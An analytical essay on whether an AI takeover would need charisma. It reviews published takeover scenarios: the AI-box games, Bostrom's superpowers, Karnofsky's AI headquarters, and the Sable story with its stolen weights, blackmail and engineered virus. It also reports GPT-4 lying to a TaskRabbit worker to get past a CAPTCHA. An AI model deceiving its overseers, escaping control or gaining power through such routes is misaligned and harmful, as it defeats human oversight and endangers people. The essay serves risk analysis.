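# Would an AI takeover need charisma and social persuasion?

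## What do takeover, charisma, persuasion and manipulation mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future that people did not intend to give them and cannot take back. A lack of charm would make AI less of a danger only if taking power requires charm. Popular depictions often give the AI the skills of a demagogue or a master manipulator, and people who doubt that a machine could be so charming tend to doubt the danger too.

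An AI system might, in principle, gain power that nobody can take back either by winning people's devotion or by doing ordinary business. In the first case, it might set up online as a spiritual and political guide revered by millions of people, who vote as it recommends and protest in the streets when a government tries to switch it off. In the second, it might run a string of small companies, renting computers, hiring drivers and lab technicians through agencies, buying a few suppliers and paying every invoice on time. Nobody would admire this second system, and most of the people working for it would never wonder who the client was. Its power would come from credit, contracts and the fact that few suppliers look closely at a customer who pays.

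### Takeover and superintelligence

Writers define "takeover" differently. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the word only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He excludes cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power, and those in which AI has made the world too complex for anyone to steer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes AI systems that choose to "wholly disempower the humans who are trying to control them".

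*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes no such moment of seizure. It argues that people have some influence over economies and governments because these have always relied on them, and that AI could weaken this influence by displacing people from one role after another. Bales's definition excludes this process. The definition at the top includes it if AI systems end up holding control, since people who delegate one decision at a time may never intend to give up control altogether. The wider definition suits a question about charisma better, because people handing over authority for convenience is an obvious way a takeover could happen without anyone being charmed.

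A takeover is narrower than a "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A takeover also requires the loss to last. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, or temporary delegation to it, is not enough. People could still keep formal authority after such a loss, as when a parliament continues to meet and vote but its votes no longer decide anything.

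An AI can become rich or capable without taking over. Bales distinguishes power-to, the ability to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Money brings power-to, and one party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and also makes other people more capable. A takeover scenario that begins with an AI earning money therefore needs an explanation of how the money leads to control over the decisions that shape civilisation.

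The other common term is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. Bostrom notes, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

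A superintelligence in this sense has superb social skills by definition, so it could be persuasive. The definition leaves open whether it would need persuasion to take over, and whether a lesser system that is brilliant at some things but clumsy with people could take over. Bostrom's later notion of a "cognitive superpower", a strategically important skill in which an AI far exceeds the rest of civilisation, allows for systems with such uneven abilities.

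### Charisma

Max Weber brought the idea of charisma into sociology in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), taking the word, which means "the gift of grace", from the vocabulary of early Christianity. He first defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is more specific. It means that people obey commands, and they normally do so partly because they believe the person giving the commands has a right to give them.

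Weber described three pure types of this belief. Legal authority rests on rules and on the right of office-holders to give orders under them. People pay a tax inspector because of the post, and would pay a successor too. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of custom, as when villagers obey a chief because they always have. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to the exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character of one individual. Weber did not expect to find any of the three in pure form in history.

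Weber's examples of charismatic figures include shamans, berserk warriors, Napoleon with his plebiscites, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who Weber thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. EBSCO's *Power and Authority* adds Nelson Mandela, Ayatollah Khomeini and Fidel Castro. Weber could include a possible swindler because, in his account, the only thing that matters is how followers regard the leader. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society accordingly treats charisma as a relationship rather than a personality trait. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority comes more from the followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism, and that Weber himself saw it that way. If that is right, a machine would have charisma if enough people thought it was exceptional and followed it for that reason, regardless of its inner life.

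Weber wrote that a charismatic leader's staff are disciples, with no salary, career or formal rules. Gifts or booty may support them, but in the pure type of charisma they despise a regular income from steady economic activity. A leader who goes too long without success is likely to lose charisma, especially if the followers see no benefit. In imperial China, a drought or a defeat could push the emperor to do public penance and even abdicate.

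Charisma is personal appeal that makes people follow someone out of devotion or admiration, rather than for pay, out of fear, or because of the position the person holds.

### Persuasion, manipulation, payment and threats

A night guard controls a warehouse gate, and a visitor wants it open. If the guard opens it because the visitor is a preacher he would follow anywhere, the visitor got in through charisma. The visitor could also get in several other ways.

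Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. For example, a visitor persuades a guard to let him in by pointing to smoke coming from the roof. The guard doesn't have to like or admire the visitor, and a dull letter containing a good argument can persuade just as well. Deception means tricking someone into a false belief, as when there is no fire and the visitor shows the guard an old photograph of smoke.

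Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. It includes the old photograph, but it doesn't require falsehood. The visitor might play on the guard's guilt over a colleague who lost her job until he stops thinking about the rules. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives a subtler example. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate than when she quotes a 10% fatality rate, although both figures are true and mean the same thing. A surgeon who picks the wording to steer the patient is relying on something other than the patient's reasoning, but philosophers disagree about whether that is manipulation.

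They disagree about much else in this area. The encyclopedia groups the main theories by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion, and it gives counterexamples to each. Theories of hidden influence miss nagging, which is done openly, and trickery theories miss peer pressure that involves no trick. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, still considers manipulation "not well understood", and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is important and difficult. The definition above follows the bypassing and trickery theories. It treats plain pressure, such as nagging, as a milder relative of coercion rather than as manipulation, which some philosophers would dispute.

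The encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics begins with charming someone into wanting to please you, which may be one reason people confuse charisma with manipulation. Either can occur without the other. A caller can manipulate a clerk into revealing a password and be forgotten by lunchtime, while a leader can inspire devotion without lying to anyone.

The visitor could also offer the guard two hundred pounds. Transactional influence means getting people to act by paying or trading with them, without changing their beliefs or loyalties. An offer is also a message, but the guard acts because of the money, and the wording hardly matters. Weber distinguished this kind of influence from authority. In his view, a bank that can dictate terms to other banks has authority over them only when its managers can give orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. He acknowledged that the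 change from one to the other is gradual, with many steps between indebtedness and debt slavery.

Finally, the visitor could threaten to hurt the guard's brother. Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes it from payment with two stock phrases: "Your money or your life" proposes to make someone worse off, while "Work for me and I will pay you" proposes to make someone better off. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on what it is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and says that he will skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Other philosophers hold that even a real offer can coerce, for example when someone offers a person a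 badly paid job while blocking their access to any other work. Philosophers would therefore disagree about whether an AI that came to own most of the employers in a region was coercing the people it offered jobs.

Real dealings mix these kinds of influence. For example, an AI client might pay its contractors but let them assume that there is a person behind the account. If they would still do the work if they knew it was an AI, the payment is what influences them and their false belief is incidental. If they would refuse, the plan depends on deception, even though they are paid.

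### Five levels of social demand

Plans for gaining power differ in how much they demand of the planner's dealings with people. Five levels cover most of the range, from the least demanding to the most:

1. No human cooperation. The plan goes through whether or not anyone agrees to anything, as when a program copies itself onto a badly secured server.
2. Ordinary business dealings. People rent out machines, deliver goods or do paid work on normal terms, and all they require is a customer who pays.
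3. Deceiving strangers briefly. A help-desk worker resets a password for a caller who claims to be an employee. The story has to hold for a few minutes.
4. Winning over a few well-placed people. An engineer with access, a senior official or a general keeps helping for months, at some personal risk, with time to reconsider and colleagues to consult.
5. Leading a mass following. Large numbers of people vote, march or fight because the leader asks them to.

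Only winning over well-placed people and leading a mass following resemble human charisma, since both normally require an attachment that lasts beyond the conversation and holds up when people have second thoughts. Even these can happen without charisma, because an official may help out of greed or her own convictions, and a blackmailer can control a general without any personal appeal. The scale ranks social difficulty and does not measure harm, so a plan that requires no one's cooperation could still be the deadliest.

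A route is one way of gaining power. All of its steps must succeed, so the most demanding step sets its level. For example, if a plan requires paying a thousand invoices and winning over one cabinet minister, its level is set by the minister. The following sections cover which level each route reaches and whether it has to go that high.

### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful

If a takeover needs charisma, then charisma is a necessary condition, meaning that the takeover could not happen without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions of human life. They are not sufficient, because a planet could have both and no people. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. In the encyclopedia's example, being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. Many abilities are neither necessary nor sufficient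 but still help, just as a good reference helps an applicant get a job, though some people get jobs without one and others fail with one.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples is that one must use the key to open a locked front door without violence. The key is necessary only because "without violence" rules out breaking in with a crowbar. Similarly, the claim that a takeover needs charisma is true if every route that avoids charisma fails at some point, so one workable route through business dealings or computer intrusion would refute it.

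Charisma could still be necessary within a particular route to takeover. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of factor an INUS condition. It is not enough by itself, but it is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together are sufficient, and other sets would produce the same result. The AI guide with millions of believers needs their devotion, but devotion alone would not give it control of a country, since the believers must also control something worth having. The client with the invoices might gain the same control without any believers.

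Arguments about AI and charisma often confuse whether charisma would help an AI take over, whether it would be enough, and whether it is necessary. Showing that an extremely persuasive AI could take over establishes that charisma would help, or at most that it would be enough, but not whether an AI without it could take over. It is also a mistake to conclude that charisma doesn't matter because it isn't necessary. An ability that shortens a ten-year plan to one year, or rescues a plan after a mistake, could account for much of the danger even if a takeover were possible without it.

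## Do published takeover scenarios assume a persuasive AI?

Most of the well-known published takeover scenarios don't depend on a charming AI, though people who doubt that a machine could be charming enough to take over often suppose they do. The AIs in these scenarios deceive people, and some befriend lonely people or gather followers, but this is usually one method among several. The main exception is a role-playing game from 2002 in which the AI can only talk.

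### The AI-box games

The game grew out of a proposal to keep a powerful AI safe by sealing it in a computer, with one text channel to a programmer, until its makers were sure it was harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a much smarter AI would talk the programmer into releasing it. When people replied that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI himself.

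Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay Russell $10 if Russell kept him in the box. In July he played David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. Other people then offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

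After the second game he wrote down a set of rules. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse for any reason or none. Only a knowing and voluntary release counts, so the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, even though a real AI could use one to escape. A single gatekeeper has sole authority to open the box and may not consult friends. The AI player also decides how any test turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can immediately supply one within the game and remove that objection.

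These rules deliberately remove every method except persuasion. Yudkowsky points out that a real AI might get out through a night janitor with a phone, and he calls bribes and hired thugs "creative solutions" to a different problem. The game tests whether talk alone can change the mind of someone determined to refuse. Even if the AI players won every time, that would not show that an AI has to escape by persuasion, and escaping is only one step towards taking over.

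The games are weak evidence even about the power of talk. Nobody has published the transcripts, so nobody can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. It could have been an argument that would work on anyone, or one that worked only on people who already took AI danger seriously. In a July 2002 message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky wrote that secrecy was part of the point, because anyone who read a transcript would say that they wouldn't have fallen for it. The gatekeepers were also an unusual group, since his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

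Other people have since won as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage calls winning "a lot easier than most people assume". These accounts make it less likely that the 2002 results depended on one man's unusual talent, although people who win are probably more eager to write about it than people who lose.

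A real gatekeeper could lose far more than ten dollars by releasing the AI, but its promises of cures and riches might also be real. A real laboratory could make sure that no single person had the power to release it. In a forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment*, a user named Arenamontanus compares the AI to a prisoner. Plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, and very few get out that way, because prisons check what jailers decide and punish those who are disloyal. Yudkowsky's rules exclude a committee of gatekeepers, though he suggests that someone else try one as a variant.

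The assumption that an AI would be kept off the internet is also out of date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls people insisting around 2005 that nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI internet access, a claim he now considers laughable. Companies now connect their AI systems to the internet because customers want them to, so those systems don't have to persuade anyone to give them access.

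### Persuasion as one skill among several

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put takeover scenarios on a more systematic footing. In its sixth chapter he lists six cognitive superpowers that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the use of each:

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
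| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging people to do what it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
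| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over |

Several of these skills can substitute for one another. An AI could escape human control by manipulating the people overseeing it or by hacking, and it could get money by stealing or earning it. Social manipulation is the obvious tool for winning support, but an AI with good enough weapons might not need support.

Bostrom also argues that an AI could use one strong skill to acquire others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research but clumsy with people could build itself social skills and might end up very persuasive.

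His takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of the improving, its intelligence rises rapidly, and it perhaps develops whichever superpowers it lacked. In the third, it secretly prepares by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by first killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

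The social demands come mostly in the third phase, when the AI pretends to be nice and has to deceive experts for much longer than a phone call to a help desk would last. But the experts don't have to like the AI. They only have to find nothing wrong with it, and a dull system might pass their tests as easily as a charming one. Bostrom gives persuasion a more active role in an Oxford University Press interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, where he says that a superintelligence with no means of affecting the physical world "may be able to manipulate humans to do its bidding". Manipulation is then a possible way for an AI to act on the physical world, but an AI that already controlled robots wouldn't need it.

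The computer scientist Ernest Davis has a broader objection, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that gave humans dominance over other animals, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be smarter than people without dominating them, as an elephant is smarter than a mouse without dominating it. If Davis is right, Bostrom's scenario is less plausible, but the objection applies to hacking and weapons research as much as to persuasion.

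Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) relies on AIs being numerous. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that they would "subtly manipulate us". He doesn't assume superintelligence, only AIs that can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer.

Developing an AI takes far more computing than running one. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 calculations and that running a copy takes about 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent computers for more copies. Karnofsky thinks that if a population like this coordinated against humanity, people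 would be in serious trouble even if no single member was cleverer than a good engineer.

People could still switch off the data centres, so Karnofsky's AIs need somewhere safe to operate, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. He suggests they could do this through manipulation, deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later. Or they might break into the servers that already run them and make it look as though they are still working for the company. If they already operate many military drones, they might defend some territory or strike a deal with a government.

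Persuasion is optional in this version. It looks more important in Karnofsky's other version, where people deliberately run very few AIs. There, one AI hacks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few human allies and starts making money. The allies seem to be part of the plan, but he notes that an AI could also rent servers by posing as a customer, since nobody has to turn up in person. Across both versions, the AIs need deception more often than any richer kind of persuasion, and neither version requires a charismatic AI.

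### The story of Sable

The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, involves much more social influence. As SuperSummary's study guide to the book recounts in detail, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve hard math problems. Sable starts thinking in a way the company's monitoring can't read, and decides it could achieve more if it were free. It knows that Galvanic will reinforce whatever reasoning solved the problems, so it mixes its own plans into that reasoning, and later copies inherit them.

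After Galvanic releases Sable to business customers, copies of Sable work together to steal its trained parameters and get 2,000 chips through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. A smaller public version lets Sable study and manipulate people everywhere. Over the next months, it befriends isolated people, runs social media personas through human proxies, swindles vulnerable people, and earns money as a remote freelancer, using computer-generated video in interviews. It also influences lobbyists, bribes researchers and turns staff at rival companies against their employers.

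Then a highly contagious virus that Sable has designed escapes from an institute in San Francisco and gives most people it infects several cancers. Each patient needs an individual cure, which Sable can design. People give it every available chip, and after a tenth of the population has died, they also let AI and robots fill the empty jobs. Later Sable works out how to improve itself safely, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

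Some of this is charisma in the full sense. Alexander's retelling includes people who think Sable is their AI boyfriend and want to prove their love, and SuperSummary mentions neighbours who play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. But Sable also gets money and labour from sources other than its admirers. It gains most of its power when frightened people hand over the world's computers in return for treatment, and they could have made the same offer to a medical program with no personality. The plot does need people to stay deceived about what Sable is and where the virus came from, but it would end the same way without the AI boyfriends or the cult.

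Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of Sable's expansion are only illustrations. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that they wanted to show "just how many options an escaped AI would have". In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that if people secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order, a superintelligence would find another channel. It might start a religion, or buy robots and build a secret laboratory, but they think it would most likely use a channel that nobody can foresee. This makes charm unnecessary in their view, but it also makes their claim hard to test, since nobody can examine a route that they can't describe.

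Alexander thinks the story is needlessly dramatic and prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write. In his outline, an AI becomes misaligned during internal testing, stays that way, reaches customers for ordinary commercial reasons and gradually gains control of the economy because handing it over makes economic sense. No step requires anyone to admire the AI. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares added hacking and bioweapons because they are still answering critics from 2005, who thought people would be too sensible to hand over the economy.

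One recent project does include a scenario built on persuasion. In January 2026 the campaign groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI is to being able to take over, and announced it in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. The site describes four scenarios and lists the capabilities each requires. In *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an AI combines communication, social engineering and long-term planning. Persuasion is necessary in this scenario but not sufficient, because the AI must also be able to break into computers and self-proliferate, which means spreading copies of itself.

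The site's other scenarios depend less on persuasion. For a takeover by self-improvement, TakeOverBench lists a single capability, AI development. That list looks too short, because a very intelligent AI would still have to turn its intelligence into control somehow. For *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, it lists long-term planning, political strategy and situational awareness (an AI's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in). Political strategy probably involves some persuasion, but these AIs start out in powerful positions and don't have to persuade anyone to put them there. The site's makers admit that such scenarios have received "only limited serious academic attention", and their lists are better evidence of what campaigners have in mind than of what a takeover would require.

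### Where the charge is fair

The idea of an irresistibly persuasive AI comes more from famous technologists than from these scenarios. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, had 3.7 million views, and Fox News reported it as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023). Altman's prediction has come partly true. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in text, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks they probably aren't yet more persuasive outside the lab.

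Altman, however, said only that such persuasion might lead to "some very strange outcomes", and he was not describing a takeover. According to the description of his 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. He evidently regards these as different dangers, and an AI could change what millions of people believe without trying to gain anything.

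Elon Musk gave a more dramatic version on 19 October 2026, when he wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" many people, gaming slang for beating someone with a single blow. He added, "I might be one of them." EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he didn't define the term or give an example. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) adds that he offered no evidence that such systems exist.

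Fiction also leads people to expect a persuasive AI. In his interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom describes a "good-story bias" that limits novels and films to scenarios that entertain, with humanlike characters and a struggle long enough for a plot. He thinks it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everyone suddenly died. An AI that seduces and persuades makes a better character than one that rents servers under a false name.

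The charge is therefore fair against Musk's remark and against writing that puts persuasion at the centre. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, for example, expects a superintelligence to have no trouble summoning "vast hordes of humans". A milder version is fair against Bostrom and Karnofsky. Both suggest that AIs could manipulate people when they need physical tasks done, but neither works through how an AI would find such helpers, convince them and stop them from changing their minds. The charge is not fair against takeover scenarios in general, because few of the people who write them think the AI must be charismatic. Bostrom, Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares all describe ways an AI could do without charisma.

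### Separate routes and shared steps

A scenario can list persuasion as optional and still be wrong, because every route to takeover might need it at some point. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate how much this matters. Nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an AI has four independent routes to takeover, each with a 5% chance of success, and one of them is persuasion. The chance that all four fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18.5%. If people became immune to AI persuasion, three routes would remain and the chance would fall only to about 14.3%.

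Now suppose that all four routes need the same persuasion step, such as winning over an official who could order a shutdown. The step succeeds half the time, and if it does, each route independently has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one route then works is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34.4%. Halving that to account for the persuasion step gives a total of 17.2%, which falls to zero if the step is blocked.

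Each route has a 5% chance overall in both cases, and the totals are nearly the same. An analyst who estimated the routes one at a time would see almost no difference between a world where immunity to persuasion barely helps and one where it prevents takeover entirely. A more persuasive AI also changes the two totals by different amounts. If the chance of takeover through the separate persuasion route doubles to 10%, the total rises from 18.5% to 22.8%. If the shared step works every time instead of half the time, the total doubles from 17.2% to 34.4%.

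Real cases could fall in between. If three routes share the persuasion step and the fourth avoids it, with the same figures as before, the total risk is 17.9%. Blocking the step lowers it to 5%, because the fourth route remains open.

This is why finding one implausible step in one scenario isn't enough to dismiss the risk of takeover. Alexander considers it reasonable to object that warnings about AI chain together many assumptions, each of which could fail. That objection is sound within a single route to takeover, where the probabilities of the steps multiply, but it does little to show that takeover in general is unlikely if other routes skip the doubtful step.

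The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same AI would be attempting all four routes, and whatever made it good at one would probably help with the others, especially if Bostrom is right that an AI can use one skill to acquire more. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the AI is capable enough for every route to work, and a 95% chance that none works. The chance that at least one route works is then 5% instead of 18.5%, and blocking persuasion doesn't change it. Yudkowsky and Soares picture something similar, but with a far higher probability of disaster. They say in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that a superintelligence would always find another channel.

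Failing at one route can also prevent an AI from trying the others. If it fails to bribe a laboratory worker, the investigation might lead its developer to shut it down. An AI that expected to get only one attempt would choose its best route, and having three others would add little to its chances. Making people harder to persuade would then help only if the AI would have chosen persuasion, and only to the extent that its second choice was less likely to succeed.

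## How far could an AI get with money and hired workers?

An AI that relies on money needs little charm. It gets money, keeps control of it, and hires people to do the physical work that software can't. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked the public how an AI with an internet connection might gain command over physical resources. Its appeal, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, opens with a story in which the AI needs one person to be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into doing some laboratory work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also groups paying people with persuading and blackmailing them in its list of ways an AI could gain power, although paying takes much less social skill.

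### Earning money

According to 80,000 Hours, an AI could steal money, trade on financial markets, sell products and services, or gain influence over wealthy people. Only the last of these would require much personal contact.

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, is the standard example of a fortune made without a public persona. Nakamoto published a design for the currency in 2008, released the software in January 2009, dealt with other programmers through emails and forum posts, and stopped communicating in 2011. Nobody has proved who Nakamoto was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Analysts estimate from the earliest transactions that Nakamoto acquired about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth roughly $100 billion at 2025 prices.

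Nakamoto did have to persuade the first users to run unfamiliar software, but did so in clear technical prose, without being seen or heard. Other people later did most of the promotion that made the coins valuable. The example is weaker evidence about spending, because almost none of the fortune has ever moved. Bitcoin is also one success among thousands of digital currencies, most of which failed.

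A more basic problem for an AI that does paid work is that its earnings belong to someone else. A model that writes software for a company's customers brings in money for the company. To have money of its own to spend, it would have to divert some of that income or secretly work for itself. If many similar models offer the same service, competition also pushes the price towards the cost of running them, leaving little profit to save. An AI could avoid this by being better than its rivals at something, or by using computers it didn't pay for.

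The best-documented trial of an AI running a business is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of the company's AI model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI safety, supplied the equipment and physical labour. In the first phase, in early 2025, the AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods.

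In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but revenue stayed small. One internal message listed it as $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most helpful changes. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. People also had to stop the two AIs from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law forbids. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

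The social skill these models lacked was the ability to refuse, not charm. Anthropic suspects that training them to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI with money would need to be able to refuse, because people would try to get the money. Later systems seem better at this. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Fortune's journalists tried to trick an Andon Labs agent called Vendo with a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and Vendo turned them down. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think people could do much better in the vending machine business. But he sells such systems, and a vending machine is about the easiest business to run.

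### Keeping control of it

An AI could hold digital currency with only a secret key, but most of what it would want to buy comes from people who expect ordinary money and a customer they can identify. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so any contract it makes has to belong to somebody else, perhaps the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. The lawyer examined RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents can hire people, and found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The site also refused to offer the lawyer any tasks because of the country on the registration form. Even a marketplace built for AI customers therefore depends on a financial system that checks who people are and where they live.

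Andon Labs ran into the same obstacle when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI called Luna. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

An AI might be able to act through a company, since the law treats companies as persons. In a 1986 book discussed in JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a firm that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owner. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. But someone still has to set up the firm, and banks generally want to know which people own or run it. An AI acting without its developer's permission would probably need a person to hold the money on its behalf, perhaps without knowing that the client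 is an AI.

The proxy could keep the money. No court would hear the AI's complaint, and making one would expose it. Suppose the AI pays the proxy $100,000 a year and the proxy expects this to last ten years. Ignoring interest, staying honest is worth $1 million to the proxy. A proxy who cares only about money would leave an account of $500,000 alone but empty one of $5 million. Ordinary firms have the same problem with their treasurers and solve it with audits, shared control of accounts and, as a last resort, the police. An AI could also use audits, but it would struggle to involve the police.

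Devotion would be useful here, because a disciple might guard $5 million without pay. Without disciples, the AI could pay its workers more as its fortune grew, or it could keep the fortune in digital currency until it needed to spend it, though that would slow it down.

### Hiring people

The idea of an AI hiring a person became famous in March 2023, when OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-4. Evaluators from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wanted to see whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

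Many retellings leave out how much the evaluators helped. They suggested using TaskRabbit, and a person operated the website for the model. They also concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources on its own. GPT-4 did produce a convincing excuse, but it only had to persuade one stranger in a short exchange.

Agents no longer need an evaluator to operate the website for them. RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026 for errands such as deliveries, photographs and attending events in person, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through channels meant for software, though people may have posted some of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. The agents just described the job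 and set a price. One offered $90 for the design of a robot body and got 31 applications. Another requested delivery of an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time.

RentAHuman has many more willing workers than work. JURIST reported in July that, by the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up. Yet in February requesters had filled only a tiny share of the roughly 12,000 places on offer, and the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings in the market on 31 May, of which requesters had already cancelled 404. Only 72 carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, and one of those came from a rival site. A second rival had no listings. The market evidently lacks AI customers with money and a use for human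 labour, not people willing to work for software.

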